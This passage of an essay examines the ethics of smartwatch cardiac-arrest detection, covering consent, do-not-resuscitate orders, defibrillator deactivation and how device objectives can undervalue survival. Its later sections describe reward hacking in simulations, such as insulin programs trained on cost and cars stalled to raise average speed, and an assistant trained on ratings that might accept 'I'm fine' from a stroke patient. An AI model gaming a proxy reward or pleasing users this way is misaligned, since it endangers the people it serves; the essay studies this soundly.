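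The objection applies less strongly to a watch. A watch may never call for help during its owner's life, the owner can take it off, and a phone call doesn't alter the owner's judgment as a brain stimulator might. But the owner's consent is weaker, because a patient receiving an implant discusses it with a doctor, while the owner of a watch taps through a few screens. The maker can also change the threshold for calling in a software update, so a wearer who agreed to one balance of missed arrests and false alarms may later have a different one.

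In a 2018 article summarised by Stanford Medicine, Klugman and colleagues discuss pills with built-in sensors and other self-acting devices. They ask whether patients understand how companies will use and share their health information, whether doctors must check the data, and who would be liable for a bad outcome. They add that patients using such products have to deal with a user agreement as well as medical consent. All four authors had advised the drug company Otsuka on digital medicine, though it did not fund the article. Watch users often have only the user agreement. Under the terms in Google's instructions, someone without an account accepts the agreement by using any part of the service. The mother whose son set up her watch could be bound by an agreement she has never seen.

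People can also change their minds when their judgment is impaired. Stanford Law School's *Digital Pills* (2015) describes a hypothetical patient with schizophrenia who lets a doctor see data from a sensor in the pills, then withdraws permission during a psychotic episode. It also raises the question of what should happen when someone with Alzheimer's disease forgets having agreed. A watch wearer with dementia might be frightened by the countdown and cancel it every time, and no setting distinguishes this from an informed refusal.

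Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors agree, before such conflicts arise, on when a doctor may intervene. The patient could also name a relative to help adjust the device. A watch could similarly message a trusted person whenever the wearer cancels an alarm. That person could check on the wearer but not overrule them.

### Overriding a device, and being overridden

Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that criteria for when people should be able to override medical devices, and when devices should override people, "remain to be developed". Richter quoted that sentence in September 2026 to describe an open problem. He proposed that a device should act by itself when a decision can't wait and the patient has no time to gather the relevant information, but that a patient who can gather it and understands the consequences should be able to stop the device.

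Under this rule, the device should clearly act in a sudden cardiac arrest, because there is no time and the person can't respond. The rule also supports the wearable defibrillator's buttons, although the buttons test only whether the patient is conscious, not whether they understand the danger.

The rule is much harder to apply to a stroke, because the person may dismiss the alarm without realising that anything is wrong. The rule would deny them an override because they don't understand the consequences, but a watch can't measure understanding. A maker could require a harder task, such as repeating a sentence aloud, but this would also stop healthy people from cancelling the alarm if they were in a meeting or didn't speak the language. For now, the device has to treat a tap as a refusal, even though some refusals will be mistaken.

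People also know things about their situation that sensors don't record. Richter discusses a fictional woman whose brain stimulator treats depression automatically. At a funeral, it might treat sadness that is appropriate. Similarly, a skier or roller coaster passenger knows when a crash detector has raised a false alarm. This is a reason to let people override a device whenever they are awake, but it doesn't settle how much control patients or doctors should have. Some of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed wanted to limit patients' control over stimulators that act on the brain's reward system, because patients might overuse them. Others wanted limits on doctors, who could otherwise change a patient's mood remotely.

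### What people say they want

Most people in one survey liked the idea of a smartwatch that detects cardiac arrest and calls for help. Van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Users’ Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection*, surveyed 1,005 Dutch smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients with conditions that raise the risk of cardiac arrest. About 90 percent of each group found the technology interesting, and 75.2 percent of the owners and 77.6 percent of the patients said they would use it. Among those willing to use it, owners would typically pay €5 a month and patients €10.

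The survey probably overstates real demand. Its introduction stressed the need for such an alerting system, and no participant had experienced a false alarm from the product. At least 30 participants seemed to confuse cardiac arrest with a heart attack, which a pulse detector would usually miss. In written comments, 98 people said the watch could reduce stress, while 23 feared it would constantly remind them of the danger.

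For *Patient and physician perspectives on smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection*, Eversdijk, Bak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 patients at raised risk, nine of them together with a partner, and 18 doctors. Themes in the interviews included how to obtain proper informed consent, who should get the technology, false alarms, locked doors, privacy and cost. The sample is too small to establish how common these concerns are.

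People can also want a device without wanting to control it. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most patients with conventional brain stimulators preferred their doctors to have the main control over the settings. Those patients had doctors who knew them, but a watch wearer who leaves the settings alone is trusting a company, and some people in the Dutch survey were uneasy about watch companies handling medical data.

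Most smartwatch owners in the survey said yes, so switching pulse detection on by default for everyone would match what the majority say they want. It would also enrol the quarter who refused or were undecided, and their most common reason was that they did not want to be resuscitated.

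## What if the wearer would refuse rescue?

Some people do not want their heart restarted, and for them a more accurate sensor is worse because it makes an unwanted rescue more likely. In the rule for when a call is worth placing, B is the benefit of a justified call. If the wearer has refused resuscitation, B may be zero or negative, and then even certainty that the heart has stopped does not justify a call made only to restart it. In the tests on patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support, the software correctly detected arrests that nobody wanted to reverse.

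### Refusal and presumed consent

A competent adult may refuse any medical treatment, even if death will follow. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, 2010), which offers guidance for US doctors, explains that patients have this right even if they are not terminally ill. A doctor who treats a patient despite a refusal commits battery, whatever the doctor's intention. To be competent, the patient must be able to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice, but disagreeing with the doctor is not evidence of incapacity.

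When a patient is unconscious in an emergency, doctors presume consent because most people would want to live. *Part 3*, the ethics chapter of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines (Elmer, Atkins and colleagues, 2025), advises starting resuscitation when a patient's wishes are uncertain, while still trying to find out what they are. The presumption applies only when those wishes are unknown, so it doesn't allow an emergency crew to ignore a refusal they know about.

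People usually refuse resuscitation in advance through a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, a doctor's instruction that staff should not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), meaning chest compressions with rescue breaths and shocks. Pope (2025), in *Do-Not-Resuscitate (DNR) Orders*, stresses that the order does not mean "do not treat". A patient with a DNR order can still receive antibiotics, a transfusion or a ventilator, and should always receive pain relief.

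Every US state has a version of the order that applies outside hospital. Generally, the doctor and either the patient or a surrogate (someone with authority to decide for the patient) must sign it. It comes with a form, bracelet or necklace that ambulance crews can recognize. A living will, which describes a person's general wishes about treatment near death, is seldom enough in an emergency. Elmer and colleagues point out that it may be vague, or may apply only once a doctor has found the patient terminally ill.

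According to Pope, responders almost always have to begin resuscitation unless someone presents them with a valid order, because searching for one takes time. Someone who wanted rescue would lose 30 to 40 percent of their chance of survival during a five-minute search, based on the earlier estimate that each minute without resuscitation lowers survival by 7 to 10 percent. Crews may therefore start CPR while somebody fetches the papers.

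### A collapse at home

Suppose a 79-year-old woman with advanced lung disease lives alone. She and her doctor have signed a do-not-resuscitate order that is valid outside hospital, and she keeps it in a kitchen drawer. Her son has given her a watch and turned on pulse detection. One evening her heart stops while she is in the bedroom.

The watch detects no pulse or movement, gets no reply to its check-ins and places the call. She really is in cardiac arrest, but the watch has no record of the order because Google's setup questions don't cover refusal of CPR.

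The dispatcher hears the watch's recorded message, which doesn't mention the do-not-resuscitate order. A neighbour who rang might have mentioned it. Unaware of the order, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and, in a country such as the Netherlands, may also alert volunteers. A volunteer who arrives first has no reason to look for the order in the kitchen and starts compressions. Raffay, Wittig and colleagues (2025), in a draft of *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, call for safeguards against unwanted resuscitation in volunteer alert systems, but an alert from a watch provides very little information that such a safeguard could use.

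The ambulance crew has to continue CPR until it finds her order refusing it. If the crew finds the order while her heart is still stopped, it should end CPR. If her heart has already restarted, she has received the CPR she declined and goes to hospital, perhaps with brain damage and on a ventilator that her order didn't cover. She or a surrogate can still refuse further treatment.

Elmer and colleagues cite a study in which emergency crews encountered DNR orders in about 10 percent of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Some of those patients still received full CPR, because relatives contradicted the order or the crew restarted the heart before reading it. A million watches might detect 270 to 670 arrests in a year, and at a rate of 10 percent, 27 to 67 of those would involve an order. The real number is probably lower because watch wearers tend to be younger and fitter.

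Without the watch, this woman would probably have died undisturbed. US crews attempt no resuscitation in about half of cardiac arrests outside hospital, partly because they find clear signs of irreversible death. A prompt automatic call brings crews before those signs appear, which helps most people but makes it more likely that she will be resuscitated against her wishes.

### Switching off, storing the order or checking a register

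The simplest remedy is to turn pulse detection off, which requires no paperwork and no judgment about whether an order is valid. But a DNR order covers only CPR, and some emergencies that trigger the watch may need other treatment. A person who refuses CPR may well want pain relief or help for a collapse caused by bleeding.

Turning off one feature may not prevent an emergency call. If a wearer fell when her heart stopped, Apple's fall detection, which is on by default for older wearers, could still place the call. She would have to find every such setting, then check them all again on her next watch. If she later changed her mind about CPR, she would also have to remember to turn the features back on.

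A maker could instead let the wearer store the order in the watch. If the software then suppressed the call, someone who wanted rescue could die, because a relative who knew the passcode might have entered an order that no doctor had signed, or someone else might be wearing the watch. It would be safer to place the call anyway and include in the recorded message that the wearer reports having an order, and where to find it. The crew would still need the signed form, but might find it several minutes sooner.

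A stored copy can also go out of date. A patient might tear up the paper form after a better diagnosis but forget to change the setting on the watch. A single yes-or-no setting also cannot represent what many people have decided. Portable medical orders, often called POLST forms, can cover CPR, the general level of treatment and whether to go to hospital. Elmer and colleagues warn that these forms vary between states, may be incomplete and may have sections that conflict. In the Resuscitation Council UK's *Ethics Guidelines*, Couper, Fritz and colleagues (2025) recommend discussing CPR as part of a wider plan for emergency care, which would be even harder to reduce to one setting.

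An official register deals with several of these problems. Some US states have electronic registers that staff can search quickly, and Raffay and colleagues recommend making advance plans available in emergency care through such registers. A doctor's signature makes forgery harder, though a register can still contain a form signed under pressure. A patient who changes her mind has one official record to correct, but responders will find the old decision until somebody updates it.

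The dispatcher needs to know who the wearer is to search a register, but Google's recording gives only a location. The wearer would have to link her identity to the watch beforehand, and a wrong match could apply one person's refusal to another. The register might also not cover a wearer travelling in another state. The dispatcher should therefore send the ambulance first and search while it is on the way. If the search found a matching order, the dispatcher could tell the crew and hold back the volunteers. This seems the best of the three remedies because a person reads the order before anyone acts on it, and a failed search would not delay help.

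### Switching off implanted defibrillators

Doctors have faced a similar conflict for years with implanted defibrillators, which can keep shocking a patient who is dying of something else. Lampert and colleagues open their paper with a relative's account of a man whose device fired 12 times in one night. The clinic adjusted it and sent him home, but it started firing again the next day.

Lampert and colleagues' guidance allows a patient to have a heart implant switched off for the same reason that a patient may refuse the implant in the first place. Ethically and legally, stopping a treatment is no different from never starting it, even if the treatment has lasted for years or the device is inside the body. US courts have applied this reasoning to ventilators and feeding tubes. The Supreme Court had not ruled on heart implants, but Lampert and colleagues see no reason to make an exception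 for them.

The guidance distinguishes switching off a device from assisted suicide by intention and cause of death. The doctor intends to remove a treatment the patient finds burdensome, and the patient then dies of the underlying disease. In assisted suicide, a drug causes the death. Doctors broadly accept this argument for defibrillators but disagree more about pacemakers, because a patient who depends on one may die soon after it stops. In a survey the guidance cites, about 10 percent of clinicians regarded switching off a pacemaker in such a patient as a form of assisted suicide or euthanasia.

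A competent patient may ask for the device to be switched off. If the patient has lost capacity, the legally recognized surrogate may ask, and should follow the patient's values, not the surrogate's own. A doctor who objects on moral grounds may decline but must involve a willing colleague. Staff can reprogram the device without an operation, and can turn off the shocks while leaving other functions on. The Heart Rhythm Society reaffirmed this guidance in March 2023.

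A DNR order does not automatically settle whether a patient's defibrillator should be switched off. Lampert and colleagues accept that a patient may refuse CPR and keep the defibrillator active, because the two treatments have different burdens. Somebody therefore has to ask the patient, which often doesn't happen. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which only 35 percent of patients who died had discussed switching off the device. Doctors had deactivated it in 42 percent, so other people may have made the decision for some patients. *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, a study of patients, families and clinicians, reports that relatives make more than half of the requests for deactivation.

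In the same Dutch study, 9 percent of patients received shocks in their last month. Lampert and colleagues put the figure at 20 percent in the last weeks of life, and *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports shocks in the last 24 hours for up to 33 percent of patients who die non-suddenly with an active device. Differences between the groups probably explain much of the range. These percentages do not separate shocks that patients had accepted from those that a conversation would have prevented, but because so few conversations took place, many of the shocks were probably avoidable.

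Guidance has improved practice somewhat. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (Al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,606 patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. The share of patients whose doctors had switched off the device's shocks rose from 7 percent in 2006 to 59 percent in 2022, but most of the rise came before 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. Doctors had switched off shocks for 59 percent of the patients who died of cancer and 45 percent of those who died of heart failure, whose decline is harder to predict. Eleven percent of all patients had received a replacement device in their last year, an obvious occasion to ask whether they still wanted shocks.

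These patients had regular appointments with specialists who could raise the matter. A watch wearer may have no doctor who knows about the feature, so a maker can't assume that people who refuse CPR will remember to turn it off. The maker could ask wearers about this during setup and again whenever they move to a new watch.

### When a relative sets up the watch

The son in the example has no authority to refuse or accept treatment for his mother while she is competent. Turning on pulse detection makes treatment she has refused more likely, though it is not itself treatment. He may not know about the order, or he may know and hope that the watch will lead to her being resuscitated despite it. The remedy is to require the wearer's own agreement, with a plain explanation that a call may lead to CPR. However, a tap on the screen can't prove who agreed, so a determined relative could still tap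 it in the wearer's place.

If his mother loses capacity, the son may not be the right person to decide. Many US states rank surrogates by law, often with a spouse ahead of an adult child, but a patient can name someone else. The person who bought the watch and manages its account may have no legal standing. Elmer and colleagues give priority to the patient's wishes, stated in person or in an advance plan, and turn to the surrogate's preference only when those wishes are uncertain.

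### Dementia, suicide attempts and overdose

A man who signed an order refusing rescue when he was first diagnosed with dementia may later enjoy his life and not remember signing it. One view is that the order should stand because he made it for this period, while he could still understand the decision. The opposing view is that responders who followed it would be letting a contented man die for values he no longer holds. Raffay and colleagues recommend involving a substitute decision-maker so that the plan continues to fit the patient over time.

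Capacity also depends on the decision. Lampert and colleagues ask for stronger proof of capacity when the consequences are more serious, so a person with dementia might be able to decide whether to wear a watch but not whether to refuse CPR. Eversdijk and colleagues note that location tracking may be justified for people with dementia who wander, but a watch that a family buys for tracking may also call emergency services, a feature nobody has discussed.

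Raffay and colleagues suggest resuscitating patients after a suicide attempt, even those with an advance directive, until the team understands the directive's background. The council's 2021 guidelines had based the decision on the patient's values and wishes, including any advance directive. The newer advice is sensible because a crew can't tell at the scene whether a document records a settled refusal or was part of the crisis. A watch has even less information, so it should call for help. A maker could also delay any request to turn the feature off. This might protect someone in a crisis, but everyone with a considered refusal would have to wait too.

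A person who uses opioids may want rescue and still fear the call, because police may come with the ambulance. Responders should not read that fear as a refusal of treatment. Leaving drugs out of the recording would not keep the police away. In the Netherlands, police regularly respond to cardiac arrests, and one volunteer in Eversdijk and colleagues' focus groups recalled officers arriving second at a scene. If fear of the police leads people to turn detection off, some of those the watch could help most will not get that help. A maker can tell wearers who may respond, but only public authorities can change which responders are sent.

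### Should anyone override a refusal?

The case for overriding a refusal is that someone resuscitated against their wishes can still decline further treatment, while withholding resuscitation from someone who had changed their mind can't be undone. People do change their minds, and an unconscious wearer can't confirm an old decision. On this argument, a watch should always call for help and a crew should always start resuscitation.

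But stopping treatment later does not undo an unwanted resuscitation. The patient may survive with brain damage and be unable to refuse treatment, which leaves the family to decide. Elmer and colleagues count physical and emotional suffering and indignity among the risks of resuscitation. Overriding refusals would also save few people, because CPR near the end of life has an extremely low success rate, according to Pope. And since anyone might have changed their mind, a rule that let any doubt override an order would make every order worthless.

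These objections apply more strongly to a crew than to a watch. A crew that has read a valid order and matched it to the patient has good evidence of a refusal and should respect it. A watch usually has no such evidence, and its call brings people who can look for the order. Real doubt about whether an order is genuine, current or relevant to the emergency is a good reason to call and begin CPR, but a belief that the wearer has chosen badly is not. If a wearer has turned pulse detection off understanding the consequences, a maker that turned it back on in a software update would override a clear decision.

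## Can a device's objective work against its wearer's survival?

Someone who does want rescue can still wear a device whose design makes rescue less likely. An objective is the quantity that engineers design or train a system to maximise or minimise. In an insulin pump, it might be the gap between the wearer's glucose and a target. A pulse detector may have no single objective, but its engineers still decide how to weigh a missed cardiac arrest against a mistaken emergency call, a flat battery or an annoyed customer. As a result, the detector can work as they intended and still fail to call for help when its wearer's heart stops.

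This can happen by four routes:

- **Survival is missing from the objective.** A fitness program that scored only daily steps would urge a wearer with chest pain to finish the walk, because the pain doesn't affect the score.
- **A proxy replaces survival.** A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Makers can't count lives saved during development, so they count detections in volunteers with a tourniquet on one arm. A detector could do better on that count without detecting more real arrests.
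- **Other people's interests outweigh survival.** A maker that raises the threshold to spare dispatchers accepts that some wearers in cardiac arrest will get no call.
- **The maker's interests outweigh survival.** These include the cost of a sensor, battery life and the number of complaints.

A device's objective can work against its wearer's survival by leaving survival out or by giving it too little weight. Engineers can address the first problem by adding survival to the objective, but the second requires them to increase its weight.

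### An alarm worth raising, except to the maker

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a justified call does 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken call does harm. Under the threshold rule, the device should call whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds 1 / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the maker bears only 1 percent of the harm of a missed arrest but all of the harm of an errant call. For the maker, the benefit of one justified call then equals the harm of only ten errant ones, so its best threshold for calling is 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9 percent.

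An alarm with a 5 percent chance of being real falls between the two thresholds. Of 100 such alarms, five are real. If a false call does one unit of harm, placing all 100 calls does 5,000 units of good and 95 units of harm. For the maker, the same calls bring 50 units of benefit and 95 units of harm. The maker therefore does better by suppressing them, which leaves five people in cardiac arrest with no call placed.

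A team that adjusts the threshold after each batch of complaints could reach the same result without anyone at the company doing this calculation or discussing what a life is worth.

The distortion comes from a maker being more exposed to one kind of mistake than the other. A maker that bore 1 percent of the harm from each would still choose the 0.1 percent threshold. There is some reason to expect unequal exposure, since false alarms produce complaints and missed arrests leave little trace. But self-interest can also push the threshold down when other people bear the burden of mistaken calls, as dispatchers did during the ski season. A maker that received the full benefit of rescues but bore only 1 percent of the harm from mistaken calls would set its threshold at 0.001 percent, a hundred times too low.

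An outsider can't identify the maker's motive from the threshold alone. A threshold of 9 percent is also correct for a maker that sincerely believes missing a justified call is only ten times as bad as making an errant one. To tell the difference, the outsider would need to see the values the maker assigned to each mistake.

Battery life is a real example of a competing interest. Shah and Sunshine write that smartwatches restrict the memory, power and network connectivity available to background software, mainly to make the battery last, and that these limits shaped Google's pulse detector. As a result, if the first test misses an arrest, the watch doesn't use its additional lights to check further. Saving power serves the wearer as well as the maker, because a watch with a flat battery detects nothing. Google's account doesn't include the number of additional arrests that a design using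 more power would catch, which is needed to judge the compromise.

### Saving money on insulin in a simulator

The best experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to earn more. If the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, the program may earn it in ways they never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

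*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxy rewards that differed from the true reward, using simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing. In five cases, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. Small neural networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop a car on the slip road indefinitely so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

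In the same paper's insulin experiment, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk from abnormal glucose, and the "true" reward was based on the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues had in mind a poorer patient who would choose the cheapest treatment. The proxy was the better objective for a patient who mainly wanted to survive, so the experiment is not a case of software sacrificing a patient's health.

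In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same type of simulator with the rewards the other way round. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. They compared the trained programs with a program that imitated a conventional insulin controller. The table shows the median health score, in thousands, from five training runs. Scores closer to zero mean lower risk.

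| How the researchers trained the program | Health score |
|---|---|
| To reduce insulin costs | −599.0 |
| To imitate a conventional controller | −72.6 |
| To reduce costs while staying close to the conventional controller's results | −47.6 |
| To reduce health risk directly | −43.4 |

Training on cost made the health score about eight times worse than the conventional controller's. The score measures risk, so it can't be converted into a number of deaths, but typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

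Cost had looked like a reasonable proxy beforehand. Under the conventional controller, the cost-based reward and the true reward tended to rise and fall together. This correlation broke down only when training pushed the simulated patient into conditions that the controller rarely produced. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under an existing controller, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that controller achieved.

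Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward:

proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here χ² measures how far the new program's mix of glucose levels and doses departs from the conventional controller's, σ is the spread of the proxy reward, and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens and is zero for a perfect proxy (r = 1).

Penalising only differences in dosing did not improve on the conventional controller. A program could keep each insulin dose only slightly below normal practice and still take the patient's glucose far from normal over time. An inspector who checked single doses could miss the problem. A watch doesn't give doses, but its maker could do something similar by raising the threshold slightly in every software update, with no single change large enough to cause concern.

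These experiments show that a cost-based objective can produce dangerous treatment even when cost and health normally go together. They are much weaker evidence of how commercial products behave. The simulator extends one that the FDA approved, but no person received the doses, and the researchers chose the mismatched rewards to study their effects. Commercial insulin controllers aim at a glucose target and limit the dose. According to its engineers, Google's watch applies a fixed sequence of tests and doesn't learn from rewards while someone wears it.

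More recent diabetes research includes a less obvious conflict. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a program that recommends actions such as eating or injecting insulin, and reports that reward design for type 1 diabetes has no accepted standard. The program's reward penalizes repeated interventions, which is sensible because people stop listening to a device that keeps interrupting them. But the penalty also applies when someone needs several interventions close together, and that person may be in the most danger. *GUIDE* limits the size of each such reward term, partly to prevent the program from exploiting it.

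### Newer ways to correct a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, such as 0.9, and train a program to perform as well as possible under the worst reward function with that correlation. Across several simulations, including insulin dosing, this produced better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Someone still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so.

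Rare events are a harder problem. In the insulin simulator, the researchers' software found no conditions outside the conventional controller's experience. They suspect it may have failed to capture rare ones, and they leave this for future work. A watch rarely encounters cardiac arrest, so the method is least reliable for the event that a pulse detector would most need it to handle.

Another approach is to have people correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe a method in which a person compares two runs, one from a program trained on the proxy and one from a trusted program. The software then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the person rejected. On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.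 However, a mathematical model generated the preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show that doctors would notice a dangerous pattern, particularly one made of small changes in dose.

### When a proxy and a delay did real harm

Hospitals have already used software that disadvantaged patients by treating their predicted health costs as a measure of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such commercial program, which helped choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

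The program predicted costs accurately, so testing those predictions would not have revealed a problem. The researchers worked with the company to make the program predict a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it concerns real patients and a product in use. But the program differed considerably from a biomonitor, because it ranked patients for a care programme over months and doctors could also refer people themselves. The closest parallel is a maker that judges its detector by complaints and cancelled alarms. An arrest that the watch missed would look like an uneventful day in that data, just as patients who received too little care looked healthy in the cost data.

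In the other case, in March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because it was concerned about false alarms, and the delay used up most of that time.

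The delay in braking was one of several contributors to the collision. Braking at once would have made the impact slower but probably would not have prevented it. The earlier failure to predict her path mattered more, and the Board named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone.

Google's grace period has the same purpose as Uber's delay, and it also uses up time that the person in danger may need. But Uber's delay took five-sixths of the time left, while a 35-second delay lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 4 to 6 percent in relative terms, based on the estimates used earlier. The watch also uses its delay to seek a response from the wearer, an opportunity Herzberg did not have with the car.

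None of the trials, company documents or news reports discussed so far describes a consumer monitor that failed its wearer because its maker gave survival too little weight, so the argument that these monitors pose this danger still rests on analogy. Google's watch missed about a third of the staged losses of pulse, but the misses don't show why Google set the threshold where it did. A real case would be hard to recognise, because a suppressed alarm produces no check-in or call, and the reasons for the threshold would be in the maker's internal records. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

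### Survival as a constraint

A maker could make survival a requirement for every design instead of weighing it against other interests. For example, it might require a detector to catch at least 70 percent of cardiac arrests in testing, then choose the design with the longest battery life from those that pass.

This remedy works well when the competing interest is the maker's own, but less well when it is the dispatcher's, because a high detection rate may bring more errant calls than emergency services will answer. The maker then also needs a limit on errant calls, and may find that no design meets both requirements. Someone also has to choose the 70 percent figure, which, like setting the threshold, requires deciding how much a rescue is worth.

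Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested constraints of this kind in simulated diabetes care in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight algorithms to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total of a separate safety penalty below a fixed limit, then tested them on simulated patients not used in training. Programs that had stayed within the limit during training often exceeded it with the new patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. This happened across diabetes types and age groups.

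A limit on an expected total applies to the average, so a program can satisfy it while badly harming a few patients, provided that it treats the others well enough. The maker of a life-critical device would need to check that the limit holds for each group of wearers, including people with poor circulation or dark skin.

### Absolute priority for survival

A stricter rule would let nothing outweigh the wearer's survival, however small the gain or great the harm. In the threshold rule, this makes the benefit of a justified call infinite, so the threshold falls to zero. The watch would have to call whenever it could not completely rule out an arrest. No wrist sensor can do that, so a watch that reassessed its wearer once a minute would place 1,440 calls a day.

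The rule also defeats its own purpose. Dispatchers would soon ignore the watch's calls, as one Colorado county did with silent crash calls from ski slopes, and the wearer would be less likely to survive a real cardiac arrest. So even a maker that cared only about survival should keep the watch from raising many doubtful alarms.

Devices that deliver treatment would cause more direct harm. An implanted defibrillator following this rule would shock at any rhythm that might be dangerous, although patients in the defibrillator trials did at least as well when their devices treated less often. An insulin controller would have no safe choice, because giving more insulin and giving less both carry some risk of death.

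Giving survival absolute priority would also take away the wearer's right to refuse. Cancel buttons and off switches slightly lower the chance of survival because people sometimes press them by mistake, so a maker that strictly followed this rule would remove them. The device would have to ignore a do-not-resuscitate order. Most people want a device to give their survival great weight, but not to override their considered decisions.

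### Simple safeguards that work separately

Engineers can also add a simple rule that overrides the main software in an obvious emergency. Kwon and colleagues call theirs a shield. If a patient's glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrate, whatever the trained program proposes. This rule uses only the current reading, so it still works if the program's predictions are wrong.

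In less urgent cases, when glucose is at or above 80 mg/dL, a more complicated part of the shield predicts the effect of each proposed action and discourages those likely to cause trouble. With the shield, the better algorithms increased time in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14 percent, and the gains extended to patients not included in training. All of the testing was done in simulation, and one of the three authors works for Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

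Safeguards can also give false alarms. Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive part between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors in the readings had made it overreact in that range, repeatedly advising the patient to take carbohydrate unnecessarily. The patient then depends on the original program just above the emergency level, where a gap in protection is worrying.

Evidence from real patients also shows that a safeguard needs its own trial, even when its logic seems obvious. The override timer on implanted defibrillators mostly triggered treatment for people who didn't need it.

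Even so, the Uber crash shows the danger of relying on one system. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. A separate braking system would not have had that software's one-second delay.

Some watches already have a partial equivalent in fall detection and pulse detection, which tend to miss different people. But if the two features share a battery, phone connection and settings menu, one fault or update can disable both.

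### Keeping AI assistants out of the decision

Many wearables now work with AI assistants that answer questions about the wearer's health data in ordinary language. An assistant has much more power when it decides whether an unresponsive wearer needs an ambulance than when it dials the emergency number at the wearer's request.

According to Shah and Sunshine, Google's pulse detector runs entirely on the watch, and no assistant takes part in the decision. Their account covers one feature of one product, so it doesn't show what other makers allow their assistants to do. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the program only recommends insulin or food, and the simulated patient may decline.

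This separation is worth keeping because developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is a proxy for a good answer. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested this. When they optimised a language model to score well with a small program that imitated human ratings, its score from a larger and more reliable judge fell from 16.37 to 9.16. An assistant trained to please might accept "I'm fine" from someone having a stroke. Letting an assistant add information to a call, such as the last thing the wearer said, carries much less risk than letting it cancel the call.

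### Strangers' lives against the wearer's

Any threshold above zero gives some weight to people other than the wearer. On the earlier assumptions, Google's trial result implies 1,100 to 2,700 errant calls for each additional survivor. If one in 1,100 errant calls led to another caller's death, by delaying an ambulance or a dispatcher's answer, the feature would save no lives on balance. The true rate is probably far lower, because dispatchers can resolve many errant calls by calling back. But a maker that ignored this risk entirely could cause more deaths than it prevented.

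People find this kind of reasoning easier to accept for other people's devices. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked US residents about self-driving cars that must kill either their passenger or a group of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, and were much less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise deaths. Such a rule could therefore lead to more deaths overall if it kept people from buying safer cars.

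The same could happen with watches, since a buyer who learned that a watch might withhold a call for a stranger's benefit could reasonably choose another brand or none. But the comparison with cars is loose, because the survey's car chooses between people in front of it and kills whichever group it doesn't spare. A watch that doesn't call leaves its wearer without help, and the possible victim of an unnecessary call is unknown and may not exist. Wearers also have a stake in both sides of the choice, because any of them may one day need an ambulance that someone else's watch has called unnecessarily.

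This supports a threshold that applies to every wearer and takes emergency services into account, but not a watch that withholds a particular call because ambulances are busy. The dispatcher knows who else is waiting and has public authority to decide who comes first, while the watch has data only on its wearer's pulse and movement. A maker can therefore prioritize the wearer's interests once an alarm passes the threshold and leave the dispatcher to weigh them against other people's, whether or not the law imposes a duty of loyalty to the wearer.

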